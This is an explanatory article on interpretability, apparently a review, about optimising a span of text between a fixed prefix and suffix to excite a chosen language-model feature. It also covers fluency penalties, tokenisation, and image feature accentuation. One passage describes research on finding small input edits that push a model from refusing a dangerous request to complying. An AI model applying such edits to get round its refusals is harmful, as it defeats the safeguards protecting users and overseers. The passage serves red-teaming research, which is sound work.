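# Context-Conditioned Activation Maximisation: Explaining a Language Model's Response to a Specific Text

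## Explaining a feature and explaining an input

Context-conditioned activation maximisation explains how one part of a language model responds to one particular text. A researcher picks a stretch of the text, leaves the surrounding words unchanged, and searches for the replacement that makes the chosen part of the model respond most strongly. The difference between the replacement and the original wording is evidence about what the response depended on in that context. The name is not standard. It combines activation maximisation, a technique from research on image networks, with a condition about context, and different groups have worked on these pieces separately. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

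### Tokens, activations and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the list, mixing in information from other positions in the text. These numbers are the model's activations. Each token position has its own list, so a twelve-token text produces twelve lists at every layer. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In Pythia-12B, an open model with about 12 billion parameters, each list in the residual stream has 5,120 entries.

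A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy case, in which one could fairly label the neuron: it is strongly active wherever the token is "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when someone alters it by hand. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, a condition known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network holds more features than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

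For this reason researchers often study directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the entries in the list. If $h$ is the list of activations at one position and $\phi$ is a list of weights, the strength of the direction there is

$$\phi^{\top}h = \sum_j \phi_j h_j .$$

A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Sparse autoencoders are currently a popular source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active components from a very large stock, and then to rebuild the original activations from those few. Each component is a latent. Its activation is

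$$f_i = \sigma(w_i^{\top}h + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, so that most latents are silent on most tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of these networks for Google's Gemma 2 models, with between about 16,400 and about a million latents each. They chose the word "latent" to keep the learned directions apart from whatever features the language model itself uses.

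Later work supports that caution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the dictionary had failed to capture much of the original computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a dictionary with frozen random directions matched trained ones on automated tests of interpretability. A correct account of what activates a latent may therefore explain little about how the model works.

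The word "feature" means both a property of the input to which some part of the network responds and the neuron, direction or latent whose response the researcher measures. The response differs from token to token, so the researcher also has to choose a readout position, the token at which to measure it. For Gemma 2, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the last token of the text.

### The strongest input anywhere

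Write $f(t)$ for the activation of the chosen feature on a text $t$. Activation maximisation in its original, global form looks for

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t} f(t),$$

the text that excites the feature more than any other text does. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Only the input changes.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), where they applied it to small image networks. They started from an image of random pixels, computed the gradient (how much the unit's activation would rise for a small change in each pixel), moved the pixels a little in that direction and repeated until the activation stopped rising. They also held the overall magnitude of the image constant. Without some such limit, scaling up the image could raise a first-layer unit's activation indefinitely, because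 its response is linear in the input. For text, which can't be scaled up this way, the limits are the vocabulary and the number of tokens.

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points per unit. For handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. For 20-by-20-pixel patches, the searches no longer led to a single pattern. So even in the first paper, "arg max" was a somewhat loose term for the best input that a particular search reached.

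Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, turned the method into a practical tool for a much larger image network, GoogLeNet. Feature visualisation is their term for using optimised inputs to show people what a feature detects; researchers who work on text sometimes call it "dreaming". They found that optimisation without constraints mostly produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Most of the work is in designing constraints that rule out such images.

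A single optimum can mislead even when it looks easy to interpret. One GoogLeNet neuron seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because the optimised image had eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, adding a term that favoured differences between them, and some of the results had no eyes. The neuron mostly responded to the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated it.

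### Searching a corpus instead

A simpler way to find out what activates a feature is to run the model over a large body of text and keep the passages on which the feature is most active. Erhan and colleagues considered this before they turned to optimisation. They objected that one does not know how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and that inspection may not reveal which part of an example caused the activation.

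Corpus search is still the standard approach for language models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which researchers collect activations over a large corpus and ask a language model to briefly summarise the passages that activate each latent. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses a simpler method. The researchers passed about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and labelled latents with the five distinct tokens that activated each one most. Of the 131,072 latents, 99% got a label, and the rest never activated on the corpus.

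Searching a corpus is more efficient when there are many features to cover, because one pass serves all of them, whereas optimisation must start afresh for each feature. For a single feature, optimisation is more efficient, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*.

Corpus examples are also real and varied, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, and they show what excites a feature weakly as well as what excites it most. But they are limited to what the corpus contains. If two properties usually occur together in it, such as a topic and the language in which people write about it, the examples cannot show which of the two the feature detects. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for making text that excites chosen latents, gives a small example. The strongest corpus examples for one latent suggested that it fires on recent celebrities, but optimised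 text excited it more by naming famous people from the past.

A plausible description drawn from corpus examples can miss the property that activates a latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their examples, described as concerning web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description produced no activation, while texts written to fit a narrower description, about the Dart programming language, produced very high activation. The paper presents this example to showcase its own method, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions fail.

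### One feature, one sentence

Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, the fifth in the tenth layer by their numbering, that activates on phrases introducing an example, including "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Suppose, for illustration, that its activation is 6 at the token "example" in the sentence "Some fruits, for example lemons, keep for weeks."

A global explanation describes what the feature responds to over all inputs. For this neuron, it would be the list of phrases just given, perhaps with the strongest trigger first, and it would not depend on the sentence about lemons.

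A local explanation is an account of why the feature responded as it did to the one input. Did the word "for" contribute to the 6, or would "example" have been enough alone? Would "for instance" have given less? Would "i.e. for example" have given more? If $t_0$ is the original sentence and $t'$ is a version with some tokens changed, all these questions concern the difference

$$f(t') - f(t_0).$$

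Two questions are mixed together here. Removing words or substituting weaker ones tests what the actual response depended on. Searching for replacements that raise the activation shows what the feature responds to more strongly in that place, which may be a trigger that the original sentence never contained. If "i.e. for example" raises the activation to 8, that shows how the neuron responds in this setting, but it does not explain the original 6.

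Olah and colleagues draw a similar line. In their vocabulary feature visualisation asks what a network is looking for, and attribution asks which part of an example made the network respond. Attribution methods assign each pixel or token a share of the responsibility, and they are cheap enough for wide use. Barez and colleagues warn, though, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is an awkward property in something meant to explain the model. (Usage of "global" varies too. For Baeumel and colleagues a global interpretation is an account of a whole model, which one could in theory assemble from accounts of all its neurons.)

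The global answer can sometimes stand in for the local one. If a feature responds to one word and nothing else, the strongest text and the sentence being explained will both contain that word. But $\arg\max f(t)$ does not depend on that sentence, and the two answers can differ in several ways.

The first is polysemanticity. Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 in their neuron almost always came from phrases about examples, but many other kinds of text could produce activations up to 5. If the lemon sentence had produced an activation of 3, the neuron might have been responding to something other than a phrase about examples, in which case the text that activates it most strongly would have suggested the wrong cause.

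A search that is free to choose every token can also combine several triggers in one string. For this neuron it produced strings such as "for EX'd example", which seem to set off several detectors at once. People rarely write like that, and the lemon sentence contains only one of the triggers. With a vocabulary the size of BERT's, there are also more than $10^{53}$ strings of twelve tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Unless the search is constrained, the string with the highest activation is likely to be nonsense too.

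### Keeping the text fluent

The usual restraint is a penalty on text that a language model finds improbable. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy of a text is the average surprise over its tokens,

$$C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and the logarithm is the natural one. Lower values mean more fluent text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, $e^{C(t)}$. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens.

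Short texts have a higher average cross-entropy than long ones because the model has little context for predicting the first tokens. Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Ordinary text of this length therefore has a perplexity of about 40, and text one standard deviation less fluent has a perplexity of about 121. They treat anything with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably within the range of natural text, which is a generous limit because it corresponds to a perplexity of about 400.

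The objective with a fluency penalty is then

$$t^{*}_{\lambda} = \arg\max_{t}\,\bigl[f(t) - \lambda\,C(t)\bigr].$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalises odd text. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective reduces to the global one, and as $\lambda$ grows the search trades more activation for fluency.

Thompson and colleagues used a search that swaps one token at a time to obtain texts for the "example" neuron, and two of these texts show how the trade-off works.

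| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Perplexity (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 32 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 2,165 |

The garbled text scores higher when $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.36 to 6.99), but the readable text scores higher when $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 to 2.45). The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.66, which is the garbled text's gain in activation (2.79) divided by its loss in fluency (4.20). No single value suits every feature, because activations come on different scales and some features respond mainly to unusual text. Thompson and colleagues therefore search with eight values at once and let the reader choose among the results.

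Olah and colleagues place constraints of this sort on a spectrum. At one end, the search is unconstrained and finds noise. At the other, it can return only items from a dataset, which makes it a corpus search, subject to the dataset's accidental correlations. A fluency penalty is somewhere in between.

The penalty makes the text more like ordinary language, but not more like the sentence under study. The readable text in the table is about programming a frequency, so a reader interested in the lemon sentence learns only that "for example" is a strong trigger in general. To explain the response to the lemon sentence, the search would have to keep "Some fruits," and "lemons, keep for weeks" as a fixed prefix and suffix and change only the words between them.

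## Optimising a span of text between a fixed prefix and suffix

Cut the text under study into three pieces. The prefix $p$ is everything before the words of interest, the suffix $s$ is everything after them, and the free span $z$ is whatever goes in between. If $z_0$ stands for the original words, then $(p, z_0, s)$ is the original text. Context-conditioned activation maximisation looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[f(p,z,s) - \lambda\,C(z,s\mid p)\bigr],$$

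where $f$ is the feature's activation at the readout position and $\lambda$ is again the weight on fluency. Only $z$ may change. The penalty is the average surprise over the span and the suffix,

$$C(z,s\mid p) = -\frac{1}{m+r}\,\bigl[\log P(z\mid p)+\log P(s\mid p,z)\bigr],$$

with $m$ tokens in the span and $r$ in the suffix.

The prefix's own surprise is missing from this formula because it makes no difference. A left-to-right model builds up the probability of a text one token at a time, so the log-probability splits into

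$$\log P(p,z,s)=\log P(p)+\log P(z\mid p)+\log P(s\mid p,z).$$

No choice of $z$ changes $\log P(p)$. Keeping it would add the same constant to every candidate's score, at least while all candidates have the same length. (If the search can insert or delete tokens, an average over the whole text divides that constant by a varying number, and it does start to matter. It is safer to leave it out.)

The penalty has to cover the suffix as well as the span, because how surprising the suffix's fixed words are depends on what precedes them. "She walked to the piano" is an ordinary beginning, but it makes "to deposit the cheque" a strange continuation, which a penalty on the span alone would miss. However, averaging over a long suffix dilutes the penalty. A single odd word that adds 9 to the total surprise adds only 0.43 to an average over 21 tokens. With short spans, it may be better to weight the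 span and suffix separately.

The prefix still affects the result, because it changes which words count as fluent. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) searched for 20-token texts that excite latents in one of Google's Gemma models. With no prefix, the model gave high probability to word fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" as the opening of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured them. The researchers then used the usual opening of a chat message as a prefix so that the first tokens would make sense.

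### Where the formulation comes from

The parts of this objective already exist, but no published study appears to combine them all by optimising text between a fixed prefix and suffix with an internal feature as the target. The closest thing to an explicit proposal is a remark by Joseph Bloom in *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025), a post about finding the circumstances in which a model would misbehave. Bloom describes the task as making a model's output as harmful as possible through small changes to a given input. One could search for natural texts that activate a relevant latent, but they might look nothing like the original context. He therefore suggests optimising the input directly with the method of Thompson and colleagues, which "might be amenable to initialisation around some initial context".

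Starting a search from a text constrains the result less than fixing part of the text, since a search that begins at the sentence about the cheque could end up replacing every word. Bloom's suggestion still ties activation maximisation to one input, though Bloom doesn't test it with an experiment.

*ContextBench*, which Bloom co-wrote, takes the idea further. Its opening illustration shows an edit to a prompt that raises a latent's activation and moves the model from refusing a dangerous request to complying. The benchmark has separate tasks for activating a latent and for editing text within a fixed context. The latent tasks search for a free-standing text, while the story tasks rewrite one sentence between fixed ones but target the model's next word instead of a latent.

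Three less closely related methods share parts of this approach. Baeumel and colleagues optimised one position in BERT's input between the two fixed markers that open and close it. These markers are formally a prefix and a suffix, but they have no content. *Automated feature labeling with token space gradient* describes a search for a one-token label inside a prompt, with a term that keeps the label natural in that prompt. Labels are scored on how well they predict when the feature is active, not on how much they excite it. For images, feature accentuation starts from a given photograph and changes it to excite a chosen feature.

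### Which words to free, and how many

Freeing a span is useful only if the feature is sensitive to the tokens there, which is easy to check beforehand. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens at each position in a text and recorded the largest drop in activation. A neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B depended on tokens near the end of the text, while a neuron in layer 17 depended much more on earlier ones. Shabalin and colleagues describe a latent, apparently for warnings about explicit material, that seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before the point of measurement, in which case optimising a span ten words earlier could improve only fluency.

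The span should also consist of whole words. Thompson and colleagues note that their search tends to get stuck when an important word consists of two tokens, because replacing either token makes the text less fluent and may not increase the activation. If the span includes only one of the two tokens, the search cannot replace the whole word.

The length of the free span affects how closely the result stays tied to the original text. With a single free token, a researcher can try the entire vocabulary, as Baeumel and colleagues did to find the most activating word for each of their neurons. This guarantees finding the true maximum over single tokens, which a search might miss. Searches over longer spans have used 10 tokens (Cardoso and colleagues), 12 (Thompson and colleagues) and 20 (Shabalin and colleagues), and the texts in *ContextBench* run from 10 to 100 tokens. If a nine-word sentence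 is given 20 free tokens, most of the text is new. The search can then activate the feature with material unrelated to the sentence, and the result drifts towards the global maximum. It seems sensible to start with one word and lengthen the span only if that word turns out not to matter.

If the span keeps its original length and there is no fluency penalty, the three quantities of interest have a fixed order:

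$$f(p,z_0,s)\;\le\;\max_{z} f(p,z,s)\;\le\;\max_{t} f(t),$$

where $t$ ranges over all texts of the same total length, with the readout at the same position. The original words are one candidate for the span, which gives the left-hand inequality, and every filled-in sentence is one of the texts $t$, which gives the other. An imperfect search can still return something worse than the original. Starting from $z_0$ and always keeping the best candidate so far prevents this. With a fluency penalty the guarantee covers the combined score only, and the winning text may have a lower activation than the original if it is fluent enough.

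### Where to measure the activation

In a left-to-right model, $h_i$, the list of activations at position $i$, depends only on the token there and on the activations before it. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) writes this as

$$h_i = \mathrm{LM}(x_i,\,h_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Nothing after the readout position can therefore change the activation. Researchers who automate the description of neurons have to allow for the same fact: in *NeuronScope* (2026), the instructions to the language model that drafts the descriptions include a reminder that a description cannot depend on words that come after the activating one.

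The readout position therefore determines how the suffix can affect the result. If the readout is at the last free token, the suffix matters only through the fluency penalty, which discourages words that don't fit with what follows. If the readout is inside the suffix, the words between the span and the readout also contribute to the activation. If the readout is mistakenly placed in the prefix, the activation is constant and the search returns text chosen only for its fluency.

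The natural place to measure an observed response is the token where it occurred. Moving the measurement by even one token can change the result. Shabalin and colleagues tried to write a text by hand that would activate two latents on the same token, one for the legalisation of drugs and one for Wonder Woman. Their attempt ended in "Wonder-weed", where the legalisation latent was active on "weed" but not on "Wonder-", and the Wonder Woman latent was active on "Wonder-" but not on "weed".

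It also helps to tie the readout to a particular word in the suffix instead of a position number, which changes whenever the span gets longer or shorter. Cardoso and colleagues measure at the last token, and part of their search adds tokens at the end. They explain that for a latent that fires only on the word "foo", a search that could only append would produce "foo foo foo", because each new token becomes the place of measurement. Changing the words before a single "foo" might activate the latent more strongly. A readout inside a fixed suffix prevents this problem because the search can't change which token is measured.

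Instead of choosing a position, a researcher can use the maximum or mean activation over all tokens as the target. In *ContextBench*, the maximum worked better than the mean as a target for latents. But if the most active token in a single text is in the prefix, replacing the span can't change that token's activation, and the maximum won't increase until another token exceeds it.

BERT is bidirectional (each position draws on the words to its left and right), so the suffix can raise or lower the activation at the free word itself. BERT doesn't give a left-to-right probability for the text, so the fluency penalty needs another model. Thompson and colleagues note that the fluency model can differ from the model under study if both split text into the same tokens, so that gradients can pass to the same inputs. In their experience, larger fluency models gave more understandable texts.

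### Staying close to the original

Bloom's phrase "small changes to a given input" implies a further constraint. One can subtract a term $\mu\,d(z,z_0)$ from the objective, where $d$ counts the tokens that differ from the original and $\mu$ sets the penalty for each. With only one free token, the term doesn't help choose between replacements, since they all differ from the original by one token. With ten, it favours edits that change fewer tokens, which a reader can compare with the original word by word.

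A replacement span can be close to the original without being fluent or explaining the model's response. Swapping one word of a ten-word span for a fragment makes the text read badly even though the change is small, while a new sentence about the beach would be fluent but have little to do with the original. Shabalin and colleagues remark that an image search constrained to stay near a starting image produces adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network do almost anything the searcher chooses. In text, readers can at least see which words were replaced, but a replacement can still work for reasons no reader would guess.

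It is also uncertain how much the fluency penalty helps. Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to a token search did not make the resulting texts noticeably easier for raters to interpret. However, their experiment used free-standing texts, so it did not test whether the penalty can also make a replacement fit the sentence when the prefix and suffix are fixed.

### A worked example: "She walked to the bank"

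In the sentence "She walked to the [bank] to deposit the cheque", the free span is "bank". This example treats each word as one token and uses a hypothetical latent that responds to dealings with banks, measured at the last word, "cheque". All numbers in the example are invented.

| Text | Activation at "cheque" (invented) | Cross-entropy of span and suffix (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original word: "bank" | 6.0 | 1.5 |
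| Neutral word: "place" | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Best word in this context: "teller" | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Best unconstrained text: "overdraft teller IBAN sterling deposit branch ledger pay cheque" | 14.0 | no penalty applied |

Replacing "bank" with "place" lowers the latent's activation by 2.5, to 3.5. This is evidence that part of the actual response depended on having "bank" there rather than a vaguer word, and that the other words can activate the latent to some extent without it. The size of the drop depends on the replacement word, so this doesn't show that "bank" is responsible for 42% of the response. If the activation were 4.4 with "office" and 2.8 with "river", the drops would be 1.6 and 3.2.

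The comparison word also determines which property of "bank" is tested. Yin and Neubig (2022) similarly argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that most explanations of a model's predicted word merge the evidence for its part of speech, number, tense and meaning. "Place" is a singular noun like "bank", so comparing the two mostly isolates meaning. Replacing "bank" with "quickly" would also change the grammar.

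The latent's activation is 1.5 higher with "teller" than with "bank", so "bank" was not the word that activates it most in this slot. Perhaps the latent responds more to the people who handle a transaction than to the building. One word is weak evidence for that, and "cashier" and "clerk" would be worth testing too.

The unconstrained text activates the latent by 6.5 more than the best word in context does, so the sentence is evidently far from the text that activates it most. The gap has several causes, because the unconstrained search could change all nine words, combine several triggers and ignore fluency. Running the search in context with $\lambda = 0$ would separate the effect of the fixed words from that of the penalty.

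The penalty can also hide the gain. At $\lambda = 1$, "teller" beats "bank" by 5.3 to 4.5. At $\lambda = 3$, "bank" wins by 1.5 to 0.9, so the search returns the original word. Someone who ran the search only at $\lambda = 3$ might conclude that no other word in that position would activate the latent more, when "teller" would but was slightly too unusual to win.

When the readout is at the free word "bank" instead of at "cheque", a left-to-right model gives the same activation, for example 4.0, whether the sentence continues "to deposit the cheque" or "to feed the ducks". At that point the model has not processed anything that distinguishes a financial bank from a riverbank, so the cheque cannot be part of an explanation of the response at "bank". BERT also processes the words after "bank", so its two activations could be quite different, perhaps 5.5 and 0.5.

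### How many spans there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one free position can hold 50,000 different things. Three free positions allow

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}$$

spans. If a computer could test 1,000 candidates a second (a figure chosen only for scale), the single position would take 50 seconds and the three positions about 4,000 years.

Practical searches therefore change one token at a time. A three-token span has only about $3 \times 50{,}000 = 150{,}000$ single-token substitutions, and testing them all would take two and a half minutes. Most methods first use a gradient estimate to pick out promising substitutions, then test only those.

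The search stops when every single substitution lowers the score, even if changing two tokens together would raise it. It can therefore miss a better word made of two tokens. Checking all the pairs would mean scoring $3 \times 50{,}000^2$, or 7.5 billion, candidates, which would take about 87 days at the same speed.

In a left-to-right model, the activations of the fixed prefix don't depend on later text, so the computer can calculate them once and reuse them for every candidate. This avoids most of the computation when the span is short and near the end of a long document. In BERT, changing one word can alter the activations at every position, so the computer has to recalculate them for each candidate.

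### When the text goes back through the tokeniser

The search chooses a span of tokens, but putting that span in a sentence means converting it to text. When the model next receives the sentence, the tokeniser may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search chose.

The obvious danger is at the joins, where neighbouring tokens can merge when the text is tokenised again. Many tokenisers store a word together with the space before it. Suppose the prefix ends in the token " the" and the search puts "ory" straight after it. The text now reads "theory", which the tokeniser will probably return as one token, " theory". The last word of the prefix has disappeared, even though the prefix was meant to stay fixed. Tokens can also merge where the span meets the suffix, and between any two tokens inside the span. Fragments like the "increa" and "maneu" that Shabalin and colleagues found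 are likely to cause this, since their meaning to a reader depends entirely on the letters that follow.

A candidate's tokens may change when it is converted to characters and back. The recorded activation then belongs to a token sequence that no typed sentence would produce. It is still a fact about the model, but it is a poor explanation of how the model handles ordinary text. The search can avoid this by running the conversion on each candidate and rejecting any whose tokens change. Checking only the final result takes less compute, but the whole search may be wasted if that result fails. Requiring the span and the suffix each to start with a token that has a leading space prevents most changes at the joins, but not within the span.

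### What could excite the feature and what did

A sceptic can accept every number in the "bank" example and still object that "teller" explains nothing, because the original sentence doesn't mention a teller. The search found text that could activate the latent in that position, but the question was what activated it in the original sentence.

This is correct about the maximum taken alone. Suppose a feature's activation is the larger of two contributions,

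$$f = \max(a, b),$$

where $a$ comes from words for places that hold money and $b$ from words for people who work there. With "bank" in the sentence, $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 0. With "teller", $b$ is 7.5. The search reports the route through $b$, while the original response came entirely through $a$. Polysemantic neurons may often behave like this.

Fixing the surrounding text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a *ContextBench* story about a healthcare plan, the aim was to make "rash", in the sense of hasty, the likely next word. Although the fixed sentences were about policy, the search produced text about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense instead.

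Cardoso and colleagues claim "causal grounding" for feature visualisation because it constructs texts that cause the activation, whereas a corpus search can pick up accidental associations. The claim is true of the constructed text, because anyone who runs the model on the sentence with "teller" will get an activation of 7.5, but it does not extend to the sentence with "bank", whose activation of 6.0 may have had a different cause.

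The best reply is to search downwards as well, for the fluent replacement that lowers the activation most:

$$z^{-} = \arg\min_{z}\,\bigl[f(p,z,s) + \lambda\,C(z,s\mid p)\bigr].$$

If replacing "bank" with some ordinary word lowers the latent from 6.0 to 2.0, the response depended on what was in that position. If no replacement lowers it much, "bank" was not needed. The token-by-token test that Thompson and colleagues used already does a small version of this. It records the drop with the worst of the 32 replacements and the drop with the best alternative. If even the best alternative causes a steep drop, the precise token matters; if only the worst does, many other words would have worked. They ran the test on texts from their own search, but it needs only a text and a feature, so it would work equally well on a sentence that a person wrote. *ContextBench* also mentions finding inputs that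 suppress latents as a possible use of its methods. *InverseScope* (2025) takes a different approach and looks for inputs that produce a similar activation rather than the largest one.

Searching downwards has its own ambiguity. The word that lowers the activation most may do so by actively inhibiting the feature, in which case the fall overstates what "bank" contributed. For a sparse autoencoder latent, many replacements may also give exactly zero, and the minimum is then a long list of words with nothing in common. A fairer baseline is the average over words that would plausibly have stood there:

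$$f(p,z_0,s) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(z\mid p,s)}\bigl[f(p,z,s)\bigr].$$

The model that proposes words for the gap must use the text on both sides of it. A left-to-right model sampling the next word conditions only on the prefix, but bidirectional models such as LLaDA, which *ContextBench* uses to fill in masked tokens, can condition on both. The average is a more direct answer to the sceptic than either extreme, because it lets us compare what was written with what might ordinarily have been written.

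Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose either "bank" or "deposit" is enough to activate another latent. Replacing one word leaves the activation high because the other is still there, so testing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. The researcher has to vary both words together, keeping "to" fixed between them, which means searching 2.5 billion pairs.

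## Changing a given photograph to excite a feature

*Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) does for a photograph roughly what the "bank" example did for a sentence. The method starts from a particular photograph and alters it so that a chosen feature of an image network responds more strongly. One example is a photograph of an iguana that excites several of GoogLeNet's output classes. An ordinary feature visualisation of one of those classes starts from noise, so it is hard to relate to the iguana. Accentuation exaggerates the parts of the iguana that excite the class, and a viewer can compare the altered photograph with the original.

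Earlier attempts to start from a photograph tended to fail in one of two ways. Without a constraint, strange shapes spread over the whole picture, as in Google's DeepDream images. When a constraint kept the picture close to the original, the activation rose but nothing visible changed. Researchers had avoided these problems by using specially trained networks or a second network that generates images. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to use neither, so that everything that appeared in the picture would come from the network under study.

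### How accentuation works

Let $x_0$ be the photograph, $x$ the altered version and $h_\ell(x)$ the activations in an early layer $\ell$. The search looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[f(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\lVert h_\ell(\tau(x))-h_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops, and the same crop applies to both pictures so that the comparison is fair. Small crops sharpen the result, but using only small ones fills the picture with tiny hallucinated objects.

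The search adjusts the waves that add up to the picture, from coarse to fine, instead of the pixels, and gives the coarse waves more weight. When Hamblin and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, they mostly got adversarial noise. They also tried MACO, a method from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) that shifts the waves but keeps their strengths fixed. It gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast, apparently because it was too restrictive.

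The distance term compares activations because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. For example, two plain pictures in slightly different greys look alike, and a picture with equal stripes of both greys looks different from either. But half of the striped picture's pixels match each plain one, so its pixel distance from either is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of the distance between the plain pictures. A penalty on pixel distance therefore allows faint patterns across the whole background. Early layers of the network respond to edges, as human vision does, so a penalty there discourages such patterns. A penalty in a late layer is too permissive, and hallucinations return.

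If $\lambda$ is too large, the photograph doesn't change, and if it is too small, the result no longer resembles the photograph. For 50 random photographs in each of two networks, the useful range of $\lambda$ varied much less between photographs than between networks, so a researcher can often set $\lambda$ once for a given layer.

The last step is to mask the changes, because on their own they can mislead. Accentuation can turn the iguana into something like a school bus, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in it, although "school bus" is among the classes the iguana inhibits most. Conversely, a photograph that already excites the feature as much as possible won't change at all. Hamblin and colleagues therefore reveal the changes only where a heatmap indicates that the original photograph contributed to the activation. They scale the heatmap against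 many other photographs, because scaling it to a single photograph would always make some region look important.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap colours the regions of a picture by how much they matter to a feature. For a picture of a barber shop that the network misclassified as a truck, a heatmap could highlight the curtain. The accentuated picture makes the curtain's folds look like the side of a truck, which suggests that the network confused the two. In another case, the network classified a picture of archery equipment as a chainsaw, and accentuation turned the orange-tipped arrows into something like a handle and the grey shafts into a blade. These examples are persuasive, but Hamblin and colleagues chose and interpreted them themselves.

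The problem is worse when two features are active in the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show pairs of sparse autoencoder latents with almost identical heatmaps, where one seems to track whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Their method edits the network's activations instead of searching for pixels. If $h$ is the list of activations for one patch of the picture, $z_k$ the latent's activation there and $w_k$ the latent's direction, the edited list is

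$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k .$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ leaves the patch unchanged, and larger values strengthen the latent. A separate network then turns the edited activations back into a picture. For one latent, the most and least activating photographs suggested that it might respond to pale tail feathers, the bird's pose or flight. Strengthening the latent turned the tail white and changed little else.

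Gu and colleagues tested such pictures by asking an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. On bird photographs with the image network DINOv3, its accuracy was 66.3% with the most activating examples, 68.2% with the edited pictures added, and 73.0% with weakly activating examples added instead. All three together gave 74.8%. Adding the edited pictures to both kinds of example raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, by less than two percentage points each time. The edits therefore help, but less than ordinary photographs that activate the latent weakly. For latents defined on patches, the edits moved the measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

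A heatmap of a feature's activation may not show what caused it, because in the type of network that Gu and colleagues studied, every patch takes in information from the whole picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patches where a feature is most active often differ from the patches that cause it to be active. One feature that looked like a detector of open mouths also needed eyes and a nose. Tokens in a language model also take in information from other tokens, so a strong activation at "cheque" doesn't show that "cheque" caused it.

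### How well accentuation did in tests

Hamblin and colleagues first checked whether the network processes accentuated photographs normally. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and accentuated each one towards its own class, using five values of $\lambda$. At each layer, they correlated the resulting activations with those for other photographs of the same class. Images optimised from noise correlated poorly. With a moderate $\lambda$, the accentuated photographs correlated better with the class's real photographs than the real photographs did with one another.

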